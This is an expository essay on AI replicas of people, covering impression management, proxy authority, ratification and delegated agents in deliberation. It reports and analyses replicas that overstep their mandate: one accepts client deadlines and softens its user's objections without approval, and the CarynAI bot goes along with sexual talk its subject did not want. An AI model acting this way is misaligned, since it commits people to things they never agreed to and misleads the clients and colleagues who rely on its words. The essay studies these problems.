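*Context collapse* is the mixing of audiences a person would normally address separately. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that this usually happens when a message written for one audience reaches another, such as a joke meant for friends that an employer reads. It adds that assistants with memory create a version of this problem over time, because they can bring up something a user mentioned in an earlier conversation.

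A replica can cause context collapse even in a private message with a single reader. One participant in Liu et al.'s study compared what they might say to a childhood friend with what they would say to a colleague they had met a week ago. A replica built from conversations with the friend could address the colleague in the same way, which would be inappropriate even if every word were typical of the original. Other participants worried about differences between platforms, since they were more formal on LinkedIn than on Facebook or X. Many originals wanted to supervise their replicas for this reason.

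Endacott's *The Work of Identity Construction in the Age of Intelligent Machines* followed professionals who used AI schedulers, which arrange meetings on a person's behalf and are much simpler than digital replicas. One scheduler worked toward such a narrow range of outcomes that its users found it hard to present themselves differently at different times. For example, someone who wants to seem busy to a salesperson and available to an old mentor needs the scheduler to reply differently to each.

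Better design can help. Coll and colleagues' system rewrites each draft to match how the original talks to that particular contact, and a replica may adapt a post for three platforms more carefully than a busy person would. But rewriting for a particular contact depends on earlier conversations with them, so with a new acquaintance the replica has to guess how the original would talk.

### Repairing mistakes

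All the originals in Liu and colleagues' study said they would take responsibility if a replica misbehaved, and most would contact the other person directly to put things right. But they might not hear about the problem from their friends, who said they would probably ignore small oddities because raising them would be awkward and their own reputation wasn't at stake. The friends would speak up only if the mistake was serious and they were close to the original. One friend thought that comparing a good friend with their replica would make an interesting conversation.

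Originals are eager to correct mistakes that interactors are mostly unwilling to mention. Transcripts help, and in one way they are better than memory, since Ruth can see exactly what her replica told someone last week. But by then the person may have acted on it or repeated it to others.

If people stayed in the conversation with their replicas, they could again correct wrong impressions as they form. *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf* (Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara, 2025) studied this kind of shared control with 18 pairs of people, using agents that stand in for someone in a voice conversation while that person does something else. But listening closely enough to step in at the right moment saves little attention. People still seem to want the option to step in. In *Enacting machine agency when AI makes one's day* (Endacott, 2024), users of a scheduler that carried out its own decisions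 came to feel that it had too much control, and took steps to get some back.

### How impressions pass to the original

*Impression transfer* means attributing to a person what one observed in their replica. The most useful account of it is *Artificial Intelligence and Impression Management* (Endacott and Leonardi, 2022), a field study of people who used two AI schedulers and of the people they were trying to meet. It identifies three ways the other party forms an impression of the user.

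In *confirmation*, the AI's behaviour reinforces what someone already thought of the person it represents. A colleague who considers Ruth impatient receives a two-word reply from her replica and feels vindicated. In *transference*, the AI's behaviour shapes the opinion. A new client who gets the same reply concludes that Ruth is impatient. In *compartmentalisation*, the recipient judges the replica separately from Ruth and thinks only that the software is curt.

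Liu and colleagues recognised all three in the friends' accounts. Some friends reasoned that a replica is "based on what the actual person is like" and drew conclusions about the person from it. Others gave the person the benefit of the doubt and would wait to see whether they behaved the same way.

People who know the original less well are more likely to transfer their impressions of a replica to the original. Endacott found this with schedulers, where contacts transferred their impressions to users they had no strong relationship with, and five of the 18 friends in Liu and colleagues' study expected the same of replicas. One of the five-minute chats shows why. A friend asked a chatbot for the worst movie it had ever watched, and it named *The Room*, a very common answer online. The friend knew that the original had never seen it and would have given a far more particular answer, and trusted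 the chatbot less from then on. A stranger would have had no reason to doubt the answer and would have formed a false belief about the original's taste.

The chatbots were also too friendly. One participant compared the effect to being "catfished", or deceived by a fake online identity. Friends can discount the extra warmth because they have years of evidence about the real person. Strangers have no other evidence, so the original will seem cold by comparison when they meet. Strangers are therefore also the most likely to believe a replica's mistakes and the least likely to report them, which makes the impressions the replica influences most the hardest for the original to correct. If candidates send replicas to first-round job interviews, as Stoller suggests they may, the interviewers will be strangers of this kind.

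Resemblance alone may not be enough to transfer impressions between a person and a replica. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) tested whether listeners attribute a familiar person's personality to a virtual character that speaks in that person's cloned voice. One experiment used a lecturer's voice with the lecturer's own students, and the other used social media creators' voices with members of their communities. Both found little transfer. The experiments tested transfer from person to character, whereas the direction that matters for replicas is from replica to person, but the results are still a reason not to assume that transfer is automatic.

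People may also judge an original for using a replica, before it has produced a word. Seven of the friends said they would read something into the choice, variously that the person was efficient, resourceful, busy or antisocial. Users of AI schedulers had the same problem, since some of their contacts found the tools rude or took them as a sign that the meeting wasn't important. Endacott's *Framing Use* lists ways users dealt with this, such as explaining that the tool would save both sides time and offering to arrange the meeting themselves if the other person preferred. These users kept some control over the impression they made by addressing it in advance.

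### When a colleague doubts the replica

Suppose Ruth's replica tells her colleague Omar that she would be happy to launch a product without a final security test. This doesn't sound like her. Any of Andersson and Elmqvist's three explanations could apply. The replica may represent Ruth inaccurately (a *schema gap*), Ruth may hold this view without Omar knowing (an *epistemic gap*), or the language model may have malfunctioned (a *model artifact*).

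All three cases feel the same to Omar, but he should react to them differently. If there is an epistemic gap, meaning the answer is true of Ruth but he didn't know it, he should change his mind about her. If bad data or a bad model produced a false answer, he should ignore it. If he guesses wrong, he either forms a false impression of Ruth or dismisses what she really thinks. Omar only needs to know whether the answer is true of her, though Andersson and Elmqvist present this as a threefold ambiguity. The difference between bad data and a bad model matters to whoever has to fix the replica.

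They suggest that a replica show its sources, which would separate what Ruth wrote from what the replica has inferred. This would help Omar a good deal, because he would know to check an answer marked as inference before he cancels a security test.

How well this works depends on how the builder made the replica. A system with retrieval can display the old messages it pasted into the prompt, and it should show their exact text because the model may have misread them. Fine-tuning spreads Ruth's opinions through the model's internal numbers, which leaves no passage to show. Genuine quotations can also mislead. Ruth wrote "No. Read the spec." to junior colleagues for eight years but has since stopped, which Omar wouldn't know without the date.

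Showing sources can also reduce Ruth's control over what she reveals. The best evidence of her view might be a private message to her manager, or something a third person told her in confidence. If the replica shows Omar that evidence, it resolves his doubt but leaks private information. Documents that Ruth wrote for the whole team avoid this problem, so showing sources suits a workplace replica built from such documents better than one built from a private inbox.

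Andersson and Elmqvist also propose warning people when a replica goes beyond what its material supports, and giving them an easy way to pass their doubts to the original. They point out that doubting a colleague's replica is socially difficult because it can feel like doubting the colleague. A button that sent Ruth the questionable answer, without requiring Omar to write a complaint, would make this easier and address the reluctance that friends described in Liu and colleagues' study. Ruth would have to read what came in, which would take some of the time the replica saved her. These are all proposals for research, and Andersson and Elmqvist have not yet tested them on real colleagues.

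### A replica with better manners

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues give an example of a deliberate mismatch, a replica that is secretly more polite than its original. Two natural comparisons lead to different judgments of it. If Ruth read a book about manners and wrote kinder emails as a result, nobody would accuse her of deceiving her staff. But if she got through meetings by repeating what a tactful friend whispered into a hidden earpiece, some of her staff would feel cheated.

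Following advice differs from using a replica in what other people can reasonably infer. A junior engineer who receives a courteous email from Ruth might conclude that she took some trouble over it and that she will be courteous when they meet. If Ruth followed advice, she did take the trouble, and practice makes her more likely to be courteous in person. If a replica added the courtesy, both conclusions may be false.

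Whether the false impression a replica gives of a person amounts to deception therefore depends on whether anybody relies on it. A supplier asking about an unpaid invoice wants the money, and a polite tone does him no harm. An engineer deciding whether to join Ruth's team wants to know what she is like to work for, and the replica misleads him about that. Battisti, a researcher at the University of Bergamo, similarly argues that AI tools may prevent romantic partners from meeting a standard of authenticity.

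Ruth could reply that she sincerely wants to be kinder and that the politer replica expresses this wish better than her old emails do. She has a point, since the wish is also a fact about her. But the replica makes it seem that she has already become kinder. She could correct that impression by telling people that the replica is set to be more diplomatic than she is. They would then stop drawing the false conclusions, but she would lose most of the credit for the politeness.

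*Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) reports an experiment with AI-suggested replies in a chat tool. People who used the tool wrote more positively and saw each other more positively, but they thought worse of a partner they suspected of using the suggested replies. This gives people a reason to keep quiet about using them. Liu and colleagues found the same conflict of interest within individuals. Most participants wanted their own replica to show only their good side, but when asked to imagine meeting someone else's replica, they wanted to see the real person.

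### CarynAI

In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old Snapchat influencer, launched a replica of herself that fans could talk to for a dollar a minute. The company Forever Voices built it using GPT-4 and 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos. About 1,000 users paid a total of $71,610 in the first week. Marjorie said she wanted to cure loneliness, but the conversations soon became sexual, and The Conversation reports that she found many of the chat logs too frightening to talk about.

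Users became increasingly aggressive, but they may not have been solely responsible for the replica's sexual talk. When The Conversation's contributors tried the bot, it brought up sex unprompted. Marjorie had also described it as a "virtual girlfriend". She and her team told Sternlicht that its sexual language had caught them off guard (*The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users*, 2023). Sternlicht found it hard to tell whether they were being honest, since sexual talk was an obvious attraction of such a product.

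The second version is better evidence that users can push a replica away from what the person it copies wants. Marjorie sold the rights to her digital version to another start-up, BanterAI, whose bot was meant to be friendly rather than romantic. Users became sexually aggressive anyway, and the bot went along with it. Marjorie said its replies disturbed her more than what the users wrote. She would presumably have ended such a conversation at the first message, but a model trained to be agreeable tends to continue it. The evidence for this episode is mostly her own account, and nobody has published the logs.

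Marjorie could not exercise any of the three powers. The replica showed a sexual persona she said she had not intended, it offered this persona to anybody who paid, and she read the logs only after the conversations were over. She also did not fully control when the replica was shut down. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reported that the first version stopped working when the chief executive of Forever Voices went to jail, accused of trying to set fire to his own apartment. Forever Voices later kept its own version running after Marjorie had moved to BanterAI. She ended the BanterAI version in early 2024, saying she felt she had lost control of the persona.

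Within days of the launch, Marjorie had also received death threats from religious groups that called her evil, and she had a bodyguard around the clock. These groups were probably condemning her decision to sell such a bot more than anything it had said to them, which is an extreme case of judging someone for having a replica at all.

### People who may gain control

Marjorie was already very good at presenting herself, but people who find it difficult may not make the impression they intend even without a replica. Someone with social anxiety may seem unfriendly. Someone whose disability makes typing slow may seem reluctant to answer, and someone writing in a second language can sound abrupt without knowing it. In Goffman's terms, others are reading expressions "given off" that have little to do with the person's attitude. A replica could remove these false signals, making the impression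 more accurate as well as more favourable.

There is little evidence that using a replica in this way helps. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-week pilot of a dating platform where replicas talked to each other first to estimate whether their users would get on. Eight of the 20 users then met people in person, and a third of the 18 meetings went badly. Measures of loneliness and social anxiety suggested some improvement, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no effect. The pilot had no control group, and the platform also included an outdoor game and an AI companion, either of which might have helped. The case for replicas for disabled people and second-language writers still rests on reasoning like that above, with no trials to support it.

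If this reasoning is right, these people can get much of the benefit while keeping all three powers. A second-language writer who asks for a draft, reads it and sends it has chosen what to say and to whom. A fully autonomous replica helps most when speed matters, as in a live conversation that moves faster than the person can type.

A replica faithful to the writer's past messages would reproduce the abruptness they want to lose, so they need one that writes differently from them. They also may not be able to tell whether a fluent draft is slightly too warm or too formal, which makes their approval less reliable than a native speaker's. A draft that came with a plain explanation of its tone in their first language would give them more control than one that was only fluent.

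## Whose act it is when a replica speaks

A replica can change what people think of the person it represents, and when it agrees to something, it can also change what that person has to do. Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate this with Maya, a hypothetical designer and team lead. She buys a product that builds an AI version of her from her emails, documents, meeting transcripts, calendar, voice samples and past project decisions. The replica drafts replies, summarises meetings, negotiates scheduling conflicts and eventually attends low-priority meetings in her place. It also softens her objections and accepts deadlines she would have questioned. Her managers like the extra responsiveness, clients like the fast answers, and colleagues start treating the replica as Maya for routine purposes. Current AI agents could do everything the replica does in this example.

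Suppose a client asks Maya whether some designs can be ready by the 14th and receives the answer "Yes, the 14th works for me." If Maya types this herself, it is an act *by* her, and she has made a promise. If a human assistant whom she has put in charge of her calendar writes it, it is an act *for* her, and it binds her as long as he stays within what she asked him to do. If a colleague instead tells the client "Maya would probably say yes," that is only a statement *about* her, which may be right or wrong but doesn't commit her to anything.

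A replica blurs these differences. The language model predicts what Maya would write, and the product sends that prediction on her behalf. The client sees her name and usual phrasing and takes the message as a promise from her, though perhaps no one decided that the prediction should become one.

A prediction about someone can matter even if nobody mistakes it for that person's act. In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, a clinic treating a man called Diego for depression uses a model of him to predict how he would react to changes in treatment. Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the model predicts otherwise. The model never speaks in his name, but if the clinic follows it, it has overruled him. Still, nobody would claim that Diego made the decision, whereas people would say that Maya accepted the deadline.

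### The argument that the words are hers

The case for holding Maya to the deadline goes like this:

1. Maya authorised the replica to act for her.
2. What an authorised proxy does within its remit counts as the act of the person who authorised it.
3. Accepting the deadline was within the replica's remit.
4. Therefore, Maya accepted the deadline.

Without the third premise, the argument would seem to make every word the replica writes hers.

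The second premise is old. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes calls the person who speaks for another the "actor" and the person who owns the words the "author". An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it, but only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". People who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything he does, but if they set limits, they own only what he does within them.

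In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig compares a spokesperson to someone with a power of attorney. If a homeowner abroad authorises someone to sign the closing papers, that person's signature completes the sale, and the owner has sold the house. A spokesperson similarly commits her *principal*, the person she represents, even if the principal is asleep or dead when she speaks. She needn't believe what she says, and if it is a lie, it is the principal's lie. But the principal must have authorised her, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that she speaks for someone else.

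Some acts can't be done by proxy. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you. Accepting a deadline is like selling a house, which a proxy can do, because the client mainly wants a date and someone bound by it. An apology is more like buttering bread, because the person Maya hurt wants her to recognise what she did, and an apology from her replica doesn't show that she has.

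### What a general mandate covers

Maya never saw the client's message, so she can't have intended to accept that particular date, but that alone doesn't free her from the promise. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best. He then counts as having bought whatever shares she buys. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, although he didn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, Maya is intentionally managing her schedule through the replica, and may have accepted the 14th without intending that date. Employees often act on general mandates too. When a human resources department hires someone, the company has hired them, even if its directors have never heard of the new employee. If authority had to cover every sentence separately, nobody could delegate a task that involved conversation.

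A better objection concerns what Maya authorised the replica to do. "Arrange my schedule" describes a task, whereas "answer as I would" describes a likeness, which is what makers of replicas usually offer. If Maya authorised only what she would have said herself, then any reply she wouldn't have given is one she didn't authorise. She would be bound by the replica's accurate answers but not by its mistakes. That suits Maya, but the client can't tell which are which, so he couldn't rely on any of them.

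If Maya has authorised a task, her replica's acceptance binds her even though she would have questioned the date, just as an investor is bound by a proxy's poor purchase. So other people can rely on a replica's commitments only if its remit is defined by tasks and limits. The replica's resemblance to Maya may make it better at the task, but the promise is hers because she authorised the task.

The softened objections are harder to deal with. Ludwig separates the gist of what a spokesperson conveys, which belongs to the principal, from any wording the principal left to the spokesperson. When the US State Department's spokeswoman Marie Harf began an answer about defeating the Islamic State with "I think there's a few stages here", reporters could fairly attribute to the administration a plan in stages, but not a claim about what Harf thought. Principals can also disavow details they never specified.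 Few people held the Trump administration to press secretary Sean Spicer's statement that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons.

Maya could disavow her replica's tone on the same grounds. But suppose she thinks a plan will fail, and the replica tells the meeting that she has "some concerns about timing". This changes the gist as well as the wording. Her colleagues go ahead, and when Maya reads the transcript she finds no false statement to disavow, because the problem is that the replica left out her warning. Bonagiri and colleagues call this kind of problem an *authorisation gap*. A replica can stay within a broad category of permission, such as commenting on plans, and still go beyond what the person would have endorsed in that situation.

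### Whether software can hold a mandate

In Ludwig's account, a proxy is an agent who acts intentionally in her role. A spokesperson, for example, means something by her words and believes she is conveying what her principal wants. If a language model has no intentions or beliefs, it isn't a proxy in this sense, and the second premise doesn't apply to it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues against treating chatbots as proxies. Promises and assertions always create commitments and entitlements between speaker and hearer, and according to the paper, treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in who is responsible for them.

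One reply is that objects can have official functions too. Ludwig's examples include banknotes and royal seals, which work because people accept them in that role. A replica might be an elaborate seal, so that whatever carries it counts as Maya's. But a person decides which document to seal, whereas a replica also produces the document. A replica therefore does too much to be a seal, though it may not understand enough to be a spokesperson.

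Understanding seems to matter less than this objection implies. An online shop's automatic confirmation commits the shop to deliver the order, even though the software that sends it understands nothing. Understanding is useful because it keeps a proxy within its remit when something unexpected happens. A human assistant allowed to accept reasonable requests will notice that this deadline falls in the week Maya is moving house, and will ask her before accepting.

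Current models can often do the same, but perhaps not reliably. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use *zone of indifference*, a term from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't trigger a fixed prohibition, and that a good delegate should sometimes stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous in context. This is a reason for Maya to keep the mandate narrow, but it doesn't show that she can't give one.

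The comparison with employees is also weak when a replica exceeds its authority. Hobbes holds that when someone only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. A client misled by an assistant who exceeded his instructions can at least make a claim against the assistant. If a replica exceeds its instructions, there is no actor to bind, so on Hobbes's principles the promise may bind nobody. Hobbes also says that anyone who deals with a representative without knowing the limits of his authority does so "at his own peril", which seems harsh on a client who thought he was writing to Maya herself.

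Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. If so, the client is justified in relying on the 14th only if Maya or someone else has accepted responsibility for what the replica says. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted.

### Words that look endorsed

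Ludwig's requirement that the audience know about the proxy is the hardest for undisclosed replicas to meet. One of his examples is a statement by Barack Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, that "neither Barack Obama nor any White House official" had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official", listeners would have thought he was talking about himself. Maya's replica writes "I" without the phrasing that would mark a spokesperson's statement as second-hand, and the client takes the word to refer to Maya.

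If nobody has told the client about the replica, the arrangement fails Ludwig's condition, whatever Maya agreed to in the product's settings. She may still owe the client his designs on the 14th, but that would be because she let him believe she had promised, not because she promised through a proxy.

Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a message signed by Maya, a message labelled as coming from her replica and a replica's draft that she has approved mean different things. Each gives the recipient different grounds for relying on it. A close imitation makes all three look like the first, and people then assume that Maya personally endorsed words she never considered.

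Disclosure may not fully solve the problem, because people may give a known replica more authority than they would give a human deputy. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on six two-hour workshops about AI clones of managers, held with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each participant wrote a short story about a future workplace where clones were common, and the group discussed it in role. The study therefore shows people's hopes and fears about clones rather than their effects on a real team. One manager preferred a clone to a human deputy because "it's your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". People know that a deputy has personal opinions and allow for them, but they may not think to allow for a replica's tendency to be agreeable and well informed.

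Another manager was comfortable with a clone that was "clarifying what's already there" but uneasy once it began "creating new responses". The use she accepted is close to Ludwig's simplest case, in which a spokesperson delivers a message the principal has written. Her distinction is hard to maintain with a digital replica because a replica, unlike a recording, composes new responses.

Andersson and Elmqvist take the strictest position, that a colleague's replica should never impersonate the colleague or commit actions on their behalf. Maya's replica would only make statements about her, such as what she wrote in a project brief or what she would probably think. This avoids most of the authorship problem, but the client would still be waiting to hear about the 14th, and quick answers to clients were part of the product's appeal.

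### Ratification

*Ratification* is the original's later acceptance of a proxy act as their own, and it can supply authority that was missing when the replica spoke. Ludwig allows a principal to endorse something a spokesperson said beyond the spokesperson's remit. The principal then stands behind the words as if she had intended them, though this doesn't "rewrite history" so that she intended them all along. Hobbes allows something similar for people who have lost their reason, who can come to count as the author of a guardian's acts only if they recover and judge those acts reasonable.

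So Maya can read the exchange the next morning, decide that the 14th is fine and adopt the promise as her own. But she can't fix the softened objection by ratifying it. If the meeting has already approved the plan, it is too late to warn her colleagues, even if she accepts that she came across as mild.

Maya may not be free to refuse, either. If the client has booked a launch event because of the replica's answer, her withdrawal would lose him money and damage his goodwill toward her. Most people in her position would accept the date and work the weekend, adopting the promise only because the replica had already made it.

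Ludwig suggests that in many contexts silence counts as endorsement, provided that the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had an opportunity to disavow it. This is reasonable for a White House press secretary, whose mistakes are reported in the news, so the president will probably hear of them. Maya's replica might send 80 messages a day. She could in principle read them all and disavow any she disagrees with, but that doesn't mean she knows what they say. If her employer points to an unread log and argues that she never objected, he has shown only that she had the opportunity to object.

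### Authority and autonomy

How much ratification Maya's replica needs depends on two things that Bonagiri and colleagues treat separately. *Authority* is what the replica may do on her behalf. With low authority it can only suggest things, with a moderate amount it can carry out limited tasks like booking appointments, and with high authority it can spend money, disclose information and commit her to decisions. *Autonomy* is how far it acts without her asking. Taking only the extremes gives four combinations:

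| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low authority** | Drafts a reply when Maya asks for one | Notices an unanswered client and shows Maya a draft |
| **High authority** | Settles a date with the client when Maya tells it to | Offers the client a date before Maya has heard of the request |

The top left is an ordinary writing assistant. Bonagiri and colleagues describe the top right as a proactive recommender, the bottom left as dormant delegated power, and the bottom right as a strong proxy agent.

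The deadline is a problem of authority, and Maya could solve it by requiring her replica to get her approval for anything that binds her. The replica could stay as proactive as before. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend that a replica allowed to draft emails should need separate permission to accept contractual commitments.

A highly autonomous replica can affect a person even when it has no authority, because a proactive system can frame her options before she starts to deliberate. If Maya first learns of the client's request from a finished draft that accepts the 14th, she can agree with one click but must write a new message to question the date. Authority that the replica holds but is not using is harder to notice. If Maya lets the replica settle one dispute in March and never withdraws the permission, the replica still has it in October, when she has forgotten about it.

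Hu and colleagues' participants reached a similar scheme by comparing clones with the levels of autonomy in self-driving cars. One manager imagined bands of decisions that her clone could approve for her team, with the clone alerting her when a decision needed her own judgement. Another wanted clones to carry a visible grade, so that people could ignore a clone below "Gold" and would carry out any command from one that had reached it. A visible grade would help meet Ludwig's condition that the audience know what the proxy may do. But a grade that covers any command gives the clone unlimited authority, which Hobbes called authority "without stint". A list of permitted tasks would protect both the manager and her staff better.

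### When delegation displaces the person

Delegation extends a person's agency when it lets them achieve something they have chosen and would otherwise have to give up. A marketing manager in Hu and colleagues' workshops imagined a family emergency on the day of an important meeting across time zones. In her scenario, she sends her avatar with talking points she uploaded beforehand, and the discussion moves forward when she would otherwise have had to cancel. But if somebody asks for a decision that the talking points don't cover and the avatar makes one up, it has taken over a choice she would have wanted to make.

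The usual safeguard is to have the person approve each message, but how well this works depends on how carefully they read. In an invented example, Maya sends 80 replies a day, and writing them herself would take three minutes each, or four hours in all. Reading each conversation and checking the draft takes a minute, or 80 minutes a day, while glancing at each draft for ten seconds takes about 13 minutes a day. Since most of the drafts are fine, a glance is nearly always enough, and she has little reason to keep spending the extra hour. But in ten seconds she can catch only problems like a rude sentence, and she will miss a date that clashes with another project.

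Tomašev and colleagues relate this to the *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. For AI agents, it is the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They also want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email outside the organisation, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. Maya could go further and divide the outgoing messages, letting "Thanks, received" go out unread and checking those that promise something.

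Careful reading helps only if Maya can still judge what she reads. One manager in the workshops feared that managers' skills would decline, saying, "The more they use it, the lazier they become." Another was happy for AI to suggest targets but wanted to go on setting them herself. In one worker's story, the clone offers to pass on a difficult message for her, adding that doing it herself would be good practice but might not get her what she wants. Hu and colleagues didn't measure any loss of skill. If it happens, though, approval becomes less reliable over time, because Maya learned to estimate how long a design will take by negotiating deadlines.

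Commitments that the original discovers late also cause problems for other people. One manager feared that a small deviation by his clone could send a project in the wrong direction, and that the team's meetings would be wasted once he overruled it. Another imagined returning to find that he had "carried a lot of blame" for things his clone had said. If Maya hears about the deadline within an hour, she can propose another date with little embarrassment, but after two weeks she can only keep the promise or break it.

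Keeping the person in the conversation would avoid this delay. Hu and colleagues mention Dittos, a system that gives someone an embodied stand-in for live meetings. Cheng and colleagues went further, with voice agents that share control with a person who is doing something else. If the person hears what the agent says and doesn't object, their silence comes closer to the endorsement Ludwig describes. But people who are multitasking miss things, so their silence is weaker evidence of endorsement than that of someone who is only listening.

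### Representatives in public deliberation

Two projects in 2026 tested delegation in practice by having AI agents represent individual people in policy discussions. These agents aren't full replicas, because they convey a person's views without trying to copy their style. But the projects show what people do when software speaks for them and they can inspect or correct it.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. It then joins discussions on its own initiative, as often as the user has specified, when it judges that it has enough in memory about the topic. In each discussion it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. A voting procedure combines the rankings to pick the winning statement.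 When the report appeared, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Users don't have to know about most of the discussions their agents join, so the agents have a good deal of autonomy. They also have some authority, because their rankings help decide which statement wins.

Opinions that the agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview with the user on the topic. Average similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, was 0.745 for the unprompted opinions and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who sat through an interview may have had more unusual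 views to begin with. Low and colleagues think the results suggest that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, many of them fulfil a mandate to "take part for me" but not one to "say what I think".

Users can correct almost everything, including the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the agent has proposed, and the site immediately recalculates the result. A weekly email also shows them the action that another model has rated most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised an opinion.

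The other 83 users did not necessarily approve what their agents wrote. Some may have read the opinions and agreed, but others probably never looked, and the numbers don't separate the two groups. Among the 8 who made changes, the site also can't distinguish users correcting an agent's mistake from users who had changed their minds. Only a mistake would show that the earlier opinion was never the user's. An edit that reaches the agent's memory affects only future discussions. Anything the agent has already said elsewhere because of the same error stays there until the user finds it, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct.

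Authorship is especially unclear when somebody proposes a new statement to vote on. The site places the statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent moves it, so a user's ranking temporarily includes a position on a text that neither the user nor the agent has considered. Low and colleagues chose the middle as an unbiased starting point, and the procedure needs a complete ranking from everyone, but it is hard to identify anyone who placed the statement there on the user's behalf.

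Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Their 746 American participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, each on a different topic. In the first, they argued for their priorities themselves in a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a 10-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for the agent that spoke for them and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated the first two about equally fair.

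Participants could follow and comment on what their representative said, but the published procedure describes no step for correcting it. They generally agreed that their representative had stated their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Some still felt shut out. One wrote, "I had no agency in the discussion", and another wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

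The second complaint fits a separate experiment by Anthis and colleagues, with 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if it spoke later in the discussion, or if it ran on one particular model. Because less cooperative agents had more influence, the mild manner of Maya's replica could make her team less likely to do what she wants, as well as weaken her reputation for bluntness, even if every opinion the replica states is hers.

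Inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain why participants preferred to speak for themselves. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' judgements of how accurately their agents had represented them, and of whether the agents had said things they wouldn't say, explained virtually none of the difference in satisfaction. A more faithful representative might therefore not have closed the gap. Part of the attraction of speaking may be the chance to reconsider. Participants moved 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after arguing in person and 13.9 after watching a representative argue. The difference is small, and those who argued in person argued only with AI agents.

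## Who gets the blame and the credit

Suppose Maya's replica answers two clients while she is on a plane. It gives the first such good advice that he doubles his order, but it quotes the second a wrong price, which costs him money. The second client will probably blame Maya. The first may feel he owes her little thanks once he learns she never saw his question.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, argue that it can be fair to blame people for bad outcomes when they use generative AI but give them less credit for good ones. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome they never intended if they were careless, for example by passing on text without checking it. To deserve credit for a good outcome, they must have made an effort, shown some talent or given something up. Generative AI removes much of the effort, so its users deserve less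 credit, but they have the same duty to take care.

The blame half of the argument depends on whether the person was careless. Someone who checks a draft properly but misses an error nobody could have foreseen has not been careless. If Maya's replica sends its own messages, she has no draft to check, so whether she was careless depends on what she did earlier, such as how well she tested the replica and which subjects she let it discuss.

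The asymmetry matters more when the output carries a person's name and style. A client who finds a mistake in a message that sounds exactly like Maya may think less of her, whereas the same mistake in a report she wrote with ChatGPT may lower his opinion of the report instead. She also has a better claim to credit for what her replica does well, since it draws on knowledge and a writing style that took her years to develop. The personal link could therefore increase the credit, the blame or both.

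### An experiment in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, ran an experiment with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one story in which a character called Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the story, Robin writes the post without AI, generates it with a standard language model or generates it with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own past writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

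Positive numbers in the table mean that Robin got more credit or blame with the personalised model than with the standard one. The effect size in brackets is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Country | Participants | Difference in credit | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 (0.58) | +1.8 (0.11) |
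| United States | 463 | +17.6 (0.68) | −2.7 (0.16) |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 (0.68) | +3.7 (0.18) |
| China | 603 | +5.1 (0.26) | +5.3 (0.34) |

Personalisation clearly raised credit in every country except China, where the difference could be due to chance. It made no reliable difference to blame in the other three countries. Chinese participants blamed Robin somewhat more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

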